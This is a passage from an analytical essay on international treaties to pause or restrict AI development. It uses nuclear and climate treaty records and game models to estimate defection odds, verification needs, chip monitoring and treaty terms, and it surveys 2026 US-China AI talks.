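In Kaplow's data, NPT members were more likely to have weapons programmes when the number of violators had recently grown. His estimates imply that each additional violator over three years roughly doubled the odds. A period of international tension could have caused both the earlier and later violations, so this does not prove that states imitate each other. But the pattern appeared only when at least a quarter of members had accepted full inspections. That fits his explanation, because states can learn little from other members' records if nobody is checking compliance.

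Trust can therefore build up or collapse. In the early 1990s South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and joined the NPT, while Argentina and Brazil ended their programmes. By Kaplow's count, no country started a new weapons programme in that decade, and 51 joined the treaty. He warns that when trust collapses, a treaty can continue to exist without influencing its members.

### From a yearly rate to defection odds

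The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow give a rough estimate of how often great powers break such agreements. By the American account, Russia kept the INF Treaty for about 17 years, START for 15, the Moscow Treaty for 8 and New START for 12. That is two breaches in a combined 52 or so years of treaty membership, or nearly 4% a year. If the United States kept all four treaties, as it maintains, the rate per party is about 2% a year. Russia has accused the United States of breaches too, and counting one of them raises the rate to about 3%.

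The estimate of 3% is only a starting point. It rests on three events, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8%. It also leaves out the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated from the beginning.

If each party's chance of defecting is the same every year and independent of the others, the defection odds are

*q = 1 − (1 − h)^(N × t)*

where *h* is the yearly rate per party, *N* the number of important parties and *t* the length of the agreement in years. At 3% a year over five years, two parties have defection odds of 26%, and ten have 78%. The required probability in the running example is then 3.2% for two parties and 9.5% for ten.

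Each cell of the table gives the defection odds over five years, followed by the required probability.

| Yearly rate per party | 2 parties | 5 parties | 10 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (all NPT members) | 1.6%; 2.1% | 3.9%; 2.1% | 7.7%; 2.3% |
| 1% | 9.6%; 2.4% | 22%; 3.0% | 39%; 4.1% |
| 3% | 26%; 3.2% | 53%; 5.3% | 78%; 9.5% |
| 10% | 65%; 6.9% | 93%; 15% | 99%; 19.5% |

The choice between the NPT rate and the great-power rate hardly matters for an agreement between two countries, but with ten it changes the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the restriction from 2.3% to 9.5%. The count should include only parties whose defection could ruin the agreement, so a country without the means to train a dangerous model can sign without making the agreement more likely to fail.

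A short agreement is also much less likely to be broken than a long one. The chance that at least one party defects is 26% when ten parties stop for one year, the same as when two parties stop for five years.

The assumption that states defect independently is probably wrong, because a war or a change in the technology could tempt several to defect at once. In the extreme case, where all ten parties defect together or not at all, the chance of a breach over five years is only 14%, and the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the restriction is 2.6%. For a given yearly rate, shared causes therefore make a first breach less likely than in the table. Mutual suspicion makes one more likely, since a state may defect because it expects others to.

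If half of all breaches stay hidden, the true rate is 6%. The chance of defection with two parties then rises from 26% to 46%, and the required probability of catastrophe rises from 3.2% to 4.6%.

### How far the record applies to AI

Nuclear treaties left each superpower with enough weapons to deter the other, so hiding a few missiles would have gained either side little, whereas a hidden AI project might give its owner a decisive lead. An AI agreement would also restrict a technology that companies and armies are eager to use, and both the United States and China could veto any punishment by the United Nations Security Council, so the yearly rate could be well above 3%.

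On the other hand, a state that breaks an AI agreement also exposes itself to the catastrophe, which gives it a reason to comply that few arms control treaties have provided. In the running example, though, that reason is enough to sustain a joint stop without punishing violators only when the probability of catastrophe is above 5%.

The pace of AI is another reason for caution. The INF violation and the CFC-11 emissions each went on for about five years or more before anyone publicly exposed them. In Gan's model, a country six months behind needs only 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. An AI breach that went unnoticed for as long as those two did could decide the race, even if the parties would have corrected it once they knew.

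For an agreement between the United States and China, a rate of 3% to 10% a year seems a reasonable prior, though this is a judgement, not a figure drawn from the datasets. Over five years, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify restrictions would then be 3.2% to 6.9%, far below the 20% needed for a country acting alone. With ten important parties and a rate of 10%, the advantage of acting together almost disappears.

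## How far can verification lower the odds of defection?

If each of two countries has a 3% to 10% chance of breaching an agreement in any year, the chance that at least one defects within five years is 26% to 65%. Verification, or checking that the parties comply, can deter a government that expects to be caught. It can also let the others resume their own work before they lose their position. Detection has to come early for the others to recover, though late detection can still deter if a penalty follows.

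### Detection in time

In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) write that from the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to detect any militarily significant violation of their treaties in time to respond. They accepted that smaller breaches might go unnoticed. Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence". Both sides could tolerate some delay in detection because they had large arsenals.

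After detecting a breach, a government still has to decide how to respond. The United States first raised the Krasnoyarsk radar with Moscow in 1983, and Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it in 1989. The delay mattered little because the radar was of hardly any use for missile defence. The dispute over Russia's banned cruise missile was also slow. The treaty's commission did not meet about it until late 2016, more than two years after the public accusation, and the United States did not name the missile until late 2017.

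Sometimes a government prefers not to act on a possible violation. In 2007 Russia tested a multiple-warhead missile that START would normally have prohibited. The United States chose not to object, and the two sides agreed that a red box on the missile's container would distinguish it from the permitted type. In an AI agreement, any months governments spent arguing over the evidence would leave them less time to respond.

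### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed three families of nuclear agreements. He found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each family, but several failures in the earlier, weaker systems.

| Agreements | Strongest system | Its record | Weaker predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
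| Bans on acquiring nuclear weapons | Inspectors visit declared sites and can investigate suspected secret ones | Detected undeclared work in Iran, otherwise nearly untested | Inspections centred on declared sites missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
| American and Russian limits on weapons | Data exchanges, inspections and satellites | One alleged serious breach, which the United States detected | Satellites alone left several accusations in dispute |
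| Bans on nuclear tests | About 300 sensor stations around the world | Detected all six known North Korean tests | Earlier sensors left doubt about a possible test in 1979 |

Baker tentatively calls American monitoring of Russia adequate, which is generous given the five-year delay before Washington raised the cruise missile with Moscow. Inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, so the United States had to find the missile with satellites and spies alone.

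Early inspections against the spread of nuclear weapons failed because their designers focused on sites that states declared and expected national intelligence agencies to find any others. Iraq came close to a bomb partly by working in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and other countries discovered this only after defeating it in the 1991 Gulf War. Dozens of states then gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, wider powers to look for secret sites.

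Even now, the IAEA is much better at checking declared sites than at finding secret ones. At declared sites, it aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material. It has no comparable method for finding secret facilities and relies heavily on tips from intelligence agencies. In 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under its strongest agreements had undeclared nuclear activities.

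Baker is cautiously optimistic about verification for AI. He considers only training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and argues that the main obstacles to verifying it (secrecy, cost and a lack of precedents) could become no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. To prepare, engineers would need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets, and governments would need to start with a limited system that they could strengthen quickly. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, but that took decades and, in the IAEA's case, a near-disaster in Iraq.

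### What inspectors would check

Verification of an AI pause would cover chips, data centres and training runs. Gan uses the example of the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China. Under that plan, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters.

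Inspectors could follow chips from the factory to the data centre. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a register of factories, chips and data centres, with inspectors at the factories who would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices.

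A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat. Its power use and network traffic also give some clues about its work. But showing that a particular computation was permitted requires evidence from inside, such as a log that the chip keeps and that nobody can alter without leaving traces. Algorithms are harder to track than chips, and as they improve, a dangerous model may need too few chips to fall under the rules.

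Verification methods are at very different stages of development in 2026. Counting chips at declared sites resembles accounting for nuclear material, and outsiders already collect some of the necessary information. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, draws on Epoch AI's public data on who owns AI chips and where the largest data centres are.

Checks built into the chips are less mature. According to the April 2025 hardware paper, existing commercial security features would often be too weak for agreements between hostile states, and protecting against physical tampering might need a new design. In November 2026, Gan still treated the effectiveness of such monitoring as an open question.

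*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a fallback for when inspectors cannot be confident about what the chips are doing. The owners must switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. Governments could do this without waiting for new technology, but they would lose the ordinary uses of those chips, so the restriction would cost more.

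### Why a one-in-three chance of detection can deter

Gan's agreement game shows how much detection a pause might need. Two countries agree to stop advancing their AI systems, and each can then secretly break the agreement. Survival is worth 1 to a country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks away unopposed. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. All these values are illustrative.

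| What happens | Probability of catastrophe | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 10% | 2.5 |
| It breaks the agreement and the other doesn't respond in time | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 20% | 0.6 |

The first payoff, for example, is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If the other country detects a breach in time, it resumes development and both end up in a race. With a probability *f* of timely detection, keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when

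*f × 1.0 + (1 − f) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5*

A fairly small chance of detection is enough to deter a country from cheating, because it would gain 0.7 if undetected but lose 1.5 if caught. That chance, *f*, must be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%.

At that level, 68% of breaches would still succeed if anyone attempted them. The agreement is safe only if governments make the calculation that Gan assumes. A government that overestimated its ability to hide a project, or cared more about control, might still attempt a breach and would probably succeed.

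A more cautious country might want a 90% chance of timely detection. That would take about six times as much monitoring, and in this example neither country would agree to pay for it. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, which would give a 49% chance of detection at the start of the pause.

Monitoring makes an agreement possible in the game, but the countries may still race if each expects the other to.

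### Why the time to respond shrinks

The 32% has to be reached within the time the follower would need to catch up with the paused leader, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. That time shrinks because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a secret project that starts later has more of it. A project started one year into the pause could catch up in 8.6 months, and one started two years in could catch up in 5.7 months. The visible gap between the countries stays the same throughout.

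A fixed inspection standard can therefore become too weak even if nobody breaks the rules. Finding a breach after ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. To keep the same chance of timely detection in half the time, inspectors have to work at twice the rate, which costs twice as much. Eventually the cost exceeds what the countries gain from cooperating. The table shows when this happens during a planned 36-month pause.

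| Cost of monitoring | Shortest response time the countries can afford | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Gan's main example | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Double | 13.8 months | It can't begin |

At half the cost, the planned end of the pause sets the limit of 31.8 months. After that date, the leader would resume before a cheating follower could catch up, and the game no longer applies.

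Slow decisions shorten the agreement too. If the leader needs one month to restart after discovering a breach, the limit in the main example falls from 18.9 months to 14.8, and a two-month delay lowers it to 10.9. Faster growth in computing power has a similar effect. If computing power doubles every three months, the limit is also 10.9 months, so an agreement that also slowed the purchase of new chips should last longer.

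Closely matched rivals have less time. Under Gan's main assumption about the cost of monitoring, an agreement could not begin if the follower had as much computing power as the leader and needed only 4.4 months to catch up. It could begin if monitoring cost half as much.

These dates depend on Gan's invented payoffs and on his assumption that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. If a temporary lead had little value, the countries would have longer to respond. His game also leaves out false alarms, which could make a government restart a race when nobody had cheated.

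### When fear weakens enforcement

Detection deters a country considering a breach only if it expects the other country to respond. In the main example, the country that discovers a breach gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so it races. If a race is dangerous enough, that country will prefer to wait, and a rival that foresees this has no reason to fear detection.

With Gan's other values unchanged, the threat to resume stops being believable when the probability of catastrophe in a race exceeds about 53%. In his scenario for catch-up times, that probability is 80%, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breach at the start of the pause. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough to make the threat believable, but at the usual monitoring cost the agreement can last only until month 10.4.

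Too little danger causes a different problem. If a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but the countries gain less from cooperating. They will therefore pay for less monitoring, and at the usual cost the agreement can last only until month 0.1.

In the running example, by contrast, a joint stop needs no punishment once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 5%, because a country that cheats exposes itself to much of the danger. Most of the extra danger in Gan's game comes from the other country's response. If a secret breach carried a risk of more than 34% even without a response, breaking the agreement would be worth less than keeping it, and neither country would need to threaten the other.

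A government's fear of catastrophe strengthens an agreement when it discourages the government from cheating, but weakens the agreement when it discourages the government from responding when another government cheats. Threatening a response less dangerous than a race, such as economic sanctions, might be more credible, but it would deter cheating only if the response hurt the cheater enough.

### How the hardware paper's threshold compares

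In the hardware paper's example, an agreement is stable if the first country to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning the resulting race. Suppose a cheat is certain to win if nobody detects the breach in time, and has an even chance otherwise. The other countries then need a 52% chance of timely detection to bring the cheat's overall chance of winning down to 74%, compared with 32% in Gan's game. The requirement is higher mainly because a race is less bad in the hardware paper's example, where it is worth about two thirds as much as the agreement, compared with two fifths in Gan's game. If winning in the hardware paper's example were worth twice as much as the agreement instead of 1.5 times, the required chance of detection would rise from 52% to 89%.

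The hardware paper also assumes that the other country always resumes once it detects a breach. This is because the paper treats defeat as no better than catastrophe, so a country that has fallen behind has nothing to lose by racing. The paper concedes that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If so, the threat to resume is not believable, which is the problem Gan raises.

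One of the paper's thresholds is also wrong. The paper says that cooperation is stable, however likely a cheater is to win, if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1 / *U*, where *U* is the value of winning relative to the agreement. Its own inequality gives 1 − 1 / *U*. When winning is worth ten times as much as the agreement, the correct threshold is 90%, not 10%, so the paper's rule could make a very fragile agreement look secure. The error doesn't affect the 74% figure.

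Chips could block forbidden computations as well as report them. That would stop most cheating directly, but a country that secretly defeated the mechanism could gain a larger lead, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted. If chips only report breaches, every country can resume the forbidden work immediately after one is reported, which helps the victims respond but could set off a sudden and dangerous race.

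### When inspection is itself a threat

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that what inspectors learn is the more serious problem. For an agreement to work, inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage. If no level of inspection does both, the states will keep arming even though both would be better off with an agreement.

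They find this problem in three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had no banned weapons to hide. It feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Its obstruction made other countries suspicious and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful limits of the time covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

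During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The superpowers agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where they thought these would reveal little else of value.

The objection applies strongly to AI. Inspectors in a data centre might learn how to attack it, steal a model or discover what the armed forces use it for. AI also has many civilian uses, and Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that states want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology. In Gan's main example, if the risk of exposure made monitoring feel twice as burdensome, the countries would never start the agreement.

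Inspectors can sometimes learn what they need without seeing everything. Baker gives the example of New START, under which inspectors counted warheads through a soft cover that hid the design. The United States and the Soviet Union also told each other where their nuclear bases were. For AI, the equivalent would be a chip that could prove its use had complied with the rules without revealing the model or the data, which is why Baker strongly emphasizes developing one.

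Both sides would also have to trust the chip. The hardware paper suggests passing every computation through two security processors, one designed by each bloc, and locking the device if their results differ. A hidden flaw in one processor would not be enough to defeat the system. Doubling the protection might raise its cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which could be acceptable, but the mechanism comparing the results would still need a casing that both blocs trusted.

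Other replies concern politics. War on the Rocks argues that rivals can reach arms control agreements even in tense times, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. According to the New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), finds that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible. But better inspection methods cannot make rivals want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* stresses that both sides must first be open to one in principle.

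### What better odds are worth

In the running example, the chance of detection needed to deter a breach depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is 4%, each country gets 1 if both stop, 1.4 if it alone cheats and 0 in a race. A 29% chance of timely detection is then enough to deter cheating. At 3% the required chance rises to 62%, and at 2.6% to 76%, because the countries gain less from the agreement and so have less to lose by breaking it. The IAEA's detection target for declared sites would meet all of these requirements, but nobody has shown that inspectors could find secret AI projects as reliably.

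Suppose verification nevertheless halves the defection odds from 0.3 to 0.15. The required probability becomes

*p\* = (1 + 0.15) / (100 × [0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.1]) = 2.6%*

which is down from 3.4%. This leaves out the cost of verification. If that cost exceeded about 0.35, or roughly a third of the domestic cost of the restriction, it would cancel the gain.

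## Which terms protect those who join first?

Better detection lowers the odds that another party will cheat. The terms of an agreement can also limit what a country loses if others cheat or never join. The table lists four such terms and shows how probable catastrophe must be to justify a restriction in the running example, with and without each term. For matching pledges and penalties, the figure is instead the probability of catastrophe above which a rival prefers to stop.

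| Term | What it changes | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties start only when all important parties have joined | The cost of being left alone | 8.75% | 2% |
| One country promises to match the other's restraint | The rival's gain from continuing | 5% | 2% |
| A country may resume when another defects | The loss after a defection | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Members impose a cost of 0.8 on an outsider | The rival's gain from continuing | 5% | 3% |

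### Waiting until enough others are bound

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified them, or formally agreed to be bound. A country that ratifies early has no obligations until enough others join. In the running example, a country with a one-in-four chance of being followed is justified in stopping first only if the probability of catastrophe is at least 8.75%. Under a treaty that takes effect only when every important party has joined, the country gives up 1 and halves the risk if the others join, and gives up nothing if they don't. The required probability is therefore 2%, however unlikely the others are to join. It rises to 3.4% if the defection odds are 0.3 once the treaty is in effect.

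A treaty gives those who join first less protection if it can take effect with lower participation. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries, needed 55 ratifications, including from industrial countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. If an AI treaty took effect once countries doing 55% of the dangerous work had joined, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it would be 14.5%, with the usual costs and leakage. With a minimum of 90%, it would be 8.9%. It would drop to 3.6% if the competitive cost also fell to 0.2 and leakage to 25% because so little work remained outside the treaty.

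The United States, with 36% of the emissions that counted toward the minimum, rejected Kyoto in 2001. The treaty could then no longer take effect without Russia, which had 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization, and the treaty took effect in February 2005. Russia's emissions had fallen so far since 1990 that its limit required no cuts. The minimum protected early members from being bound almost alone, but it gave Russia a strong bargaining position and did not bring the United States in.

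Requiring everyone to join often fails, as Scott Barrett explains in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No world government can compel countries to join a treaty or stay in it, so the treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose ten equal countries each do a tenth of the dangerous work, and stopping costs each of them 1, with no leakage or competitive cost. Each country that stops removes 5% of the risk for everyone. At a 6% probability of catastrophe, that is worth 0.3 to every country. If four countries agree to stop, each gains 1.2, slightly more than the cost. If one left, the other three would gain only 0.9 each and would resume the work, so all four stay in the agreement. Joining would cost a fifth country 1 and gain it only another 0.3, so it stays out and still gets the 1.2.

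At a 12% probability, each country's restraint is worth 0.6, and two members are enough to sustain a treaty. The stable treaty has shrunk from four members to two, even though the gain to each country if all ten stopped has risen from 2 to 5. Barrett, using a more general model, also concluded that a self-enforcing treaty can have many members only when they have little to gain from cooperating.

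A rule that all ten must join would solve this if countries believed it. But if one refused, the other nine would still gain 1.7 each by going ahead, so they would be tempted to drop the rule. The country that refused would then get 2.7, compared with 2 if it had joined. Under a weakest-link rule, nine countries gain nothing by stopping without the tenth, so their threat not to stop without it is believable, and each country has a reason to join.

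### Matching what a rival does

A matching pledge ties one party's restraint to another's. In the running example, suppose country A promises to stop if B does, and otherwise to continue. At a 4% probability of catastrophe, B gets 1 by stopping, because A then stops too, and 0 by continuing. Without the pledge, B could have got 1.4 by continuing while A stopped. With it, B prefers to stop whenever the probability exceeds 2%. However, A would gain by breaking its promise at any probability below 5%, so B needs some assurance that A will keep it.

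The European Union made such a pledge under the Copenhagen Accord, a 2009 political agreement on climate. It promised to cut emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts and developing countries contributed adequately. It never moved to the 30% target. Countries could disagree about which cuts were "comparable", since they had different starting points and industries.

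In *Price carbon — I will if you will* (2015), David MacKay, Peter Cramton and colleagues proposed that countries match a single carbon price rather than set separate national targets, because governments could compare one number more easily. A limit on the computing power used for training might serve the same purpose in AI, though better algorithms would gradually allow more dangerous models within that limit.

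### The right to resume

The calculation for defection odds of 0.3 assumed that a country keeps its restriction after another party breaks the agreement. Suppose instead that it discovers the breach early, resumes development and loses only 0.5 in total, with no lasting reduction in risk. The required probability falls from 3.4% to

*(0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (100 × 0.7 × 0.5) = 2.4%*

If a country can resume AI development when others defect, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify its restrictions falls from 6.2% to 3.5%, given defection odds of 0.6. This right to resume is worth much less if the country finds out about the defection too late.

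Nuclear treaties usually let a member leave after giving notice. The INF Treaty required six months' notice. The United States gave it in February 2019 and suspended its own obligations at the same time, because it believed a Russian cruise missile violated the treaty's limit. Leaving freed the United States from that limit but ended the treaty.

The right to withdraw can also help a country that wants the weapon. The NPT lets members leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger their supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. An AI treaty with a three-month notice period could effectively give the other members less than three months to respond if a departing state had prepared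 beforehand.

A treaty can also allow its members a limited response when an outsider exceeds its limits. The London naval treaty of 1936 let Britain, France and the United States exceed its limits if an outsider did. In 1938, after Japan refused to disclose its shipbuilding plans, they raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 tons to 45,000. They kept a limit while protecting themselves against Japan, though war soon made the treaty irrelevant. An AI agreement could similarly raise its ceiling on training by a fixed amount when an outsider exceeded it, so that one breach would not immediately restart an unlimited race.

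### Making it expensive to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol combined a minimum level of participation with trade penalties for non-members. It took effect in 1989, once at least 11 states responsible for two thirds of the world's consumption of the restricted chemicals had ratified it. From 1990 its members had to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members, and the treaty also provided for restrictions on products containing them. A factory that moved to a country outside the treaty would therefore lose its best customers, which reduced both leakage and the reward for staying out.

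Every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett gives the trade measures much of the credit, because once enough countries had joined, the rest were better off joining too. But members also agreed in 1990 to create a fund that would pay developing countries' compliance costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. We can't tell from the record how much of the effect came from the trade measures and how much from the fund. Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals also made joining cheaper for everyone.

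William Nordhaus (2015) studied penalties on their own in *Climate Clubs*. His model divides the world into 15 regions that each act in their own interest. Without cooperation, they cut emissions only about a tenth as much as would be best for the world. In his proposed club, members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. A region joins if the tariff would cost it more than cutting its emissions would, after subtracting the benefits it gets from those cuts.

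With no tariff, no club survives at any carbon price tested, from $12.50 to $100 a tonne. At $25, a tariff of a few per cent attracts most regions. At $100, even a 10% tariff leaves participation well short of complete, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price while the damage from the tariff stays the same.

AI restrictions could face the same limit. In the running example, a rival is indifferent between joining and staying out when the probability of catastrophe is 5%. A penalty of 0.8 for staying out lowers that threshold to 3%, and a penalty of 1.2 lowers it to 2%. But if continuing alone gained the rival 5 instead of 1, it would take a penalty of 4, four times the domestic cost of the restriction, just to keep the threshold at 5%. Tariffs may persuade a middling power to join, but they are unlikely to persuade a state that expects superintelligence to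 make it dominant.

### Plan A, the draft treaty and the cartel

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, an agreement to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It would start with the United States and China, so neither would be bound before the other. All countries with major AI programmes or important parts of the chip supply chain would eventually join. Each would regulate its own companies and monitor the others, according to Rodriguez and Cox's *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an account of an interview with project leader Daniel Kokotajlo.

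Under Plan A's most unusual term, if the agreement collapsed, the parties would destroy the computing power they had built since it began. Each could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or they could build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each side could then destroy the other's data centres without attacking its home territory.

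In Gan's model, growing computing power steadily shortens the time that a country has to respond to a breach. Destroying the new chips would undo much of that growth, but it would not affect chips in a secret data centre or what researchers had learned in the meantime. Rodriguez and Cox report the reply that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, so a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up. That forecast could prove wrong if someone developed a better algorithm.

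The term might also give one side a reason to want the agreement to fail. If the United States built more new chips than China under the agreement, it would lose more when the agreement ended, so China might want a breakdown. Each government would also have to trust the other with a switch that could accidentally disable a valuable industry.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is closer to a complete halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research, while people kept access to current, safe AI. If MIRI's weakest-link view of the race is right, a high minimum for participation would be credible, since a partial coalition would achieve little. But any capable state could then stop the treaty from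 taking effect by refusing to join, so the coalition would need something to offer or threaten, and access to advanced chips is the obvious candidate.

In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose a club with a narrower aim. They consider traditional arms control unsuitable because military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart. In their "AI cartel", leading states and companies would adopt standards that make the difference visible, for example by using distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies that complied could charge governments more and get help with their costs, while those that refused could lose access to lucrative markets.

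These benefits don't depend on everyone joining, so a company risks less by joining early. The cartel also requires much less than Plan A or MIRI's draft. Its members could keep building more capable systems, so it would do little to reduce the danger of losing control of them. It might help most by making a later restriction easier to verify.

### What governments have agreed so far

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). All six accepted the accord together, so none had to go first. But it is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it sets no limit on development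 and leaves out Chinese developers.

The United States and China were holding talks at the same time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Both governments described the result of the following week's summit similarly: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a channel for reporting incidents, and another meeting in November (for the Chinese account, Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026; for the American account, Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

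These arrangements don't restrict AI development. The incident channel could eventually support a right to resume by helping a government tell an accident from a breach. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo points out that both countries would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows.

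After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding therefore has two essential parties but no known consequence for a breach. In Shenzhen, Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" that might stifle the technology.

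UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, about a week before that date. Neither government appears to have publicly confirmed that the round took place.

Stanciuc reports that chip export controls were not part of the September talks, so the United States was not offering China better access to chips in return for restraint. On 16 November the United States tightened the controls. A penalty that China suffers whether or not it cooperates gives it no reason to join a restriction. An offer to relax the controls may also lose value. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy as it tried to build its own.

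### When everyone waits

Conditional promises can leave everybody waiting. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Even if each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would do so is about 10%. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. The United States and China signed but never ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification to match the American position.

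A treaty that takes effect only once a long list of states has joined protects those who join first, but it lets any other state on the list block it. An AI treaty could avoid much of this problem by requiring only the states able to train the most dangerous models. If each required state independently has an 80% chance of joining, the treaty takes effect 64% of the time with two required states and 11% of the time with ten. Developers would still be making progress while governments waited for the required states to join.

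A country could instead restrict AI for a limited period and continue only if named rivals joined before the period ended. This is like one of Osgood's small first steps, except that it limits how long the restriction lasts instead of how strict it is. If the full restriction would last 36 months and the country first commits to three, the probability of catastrophe must be at least 4.3% to justify the plan when the chance that rivals join is 10%. When that chance is 5%, the probability must be at least 6.3%.

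The pause should be shorter than the time rivals need to catch up. A leading country could therefore pause for some months, perhaps a year on Gan's assumptions, but a leading company could pause for only weeks. But a short pause is easier for rivals to ignore, because they know it will soon end. The first mover can give them more reason to respond by publishing in advance exactly what they must do for it to extend the pause, and by accepting the same inspections it asks of them.
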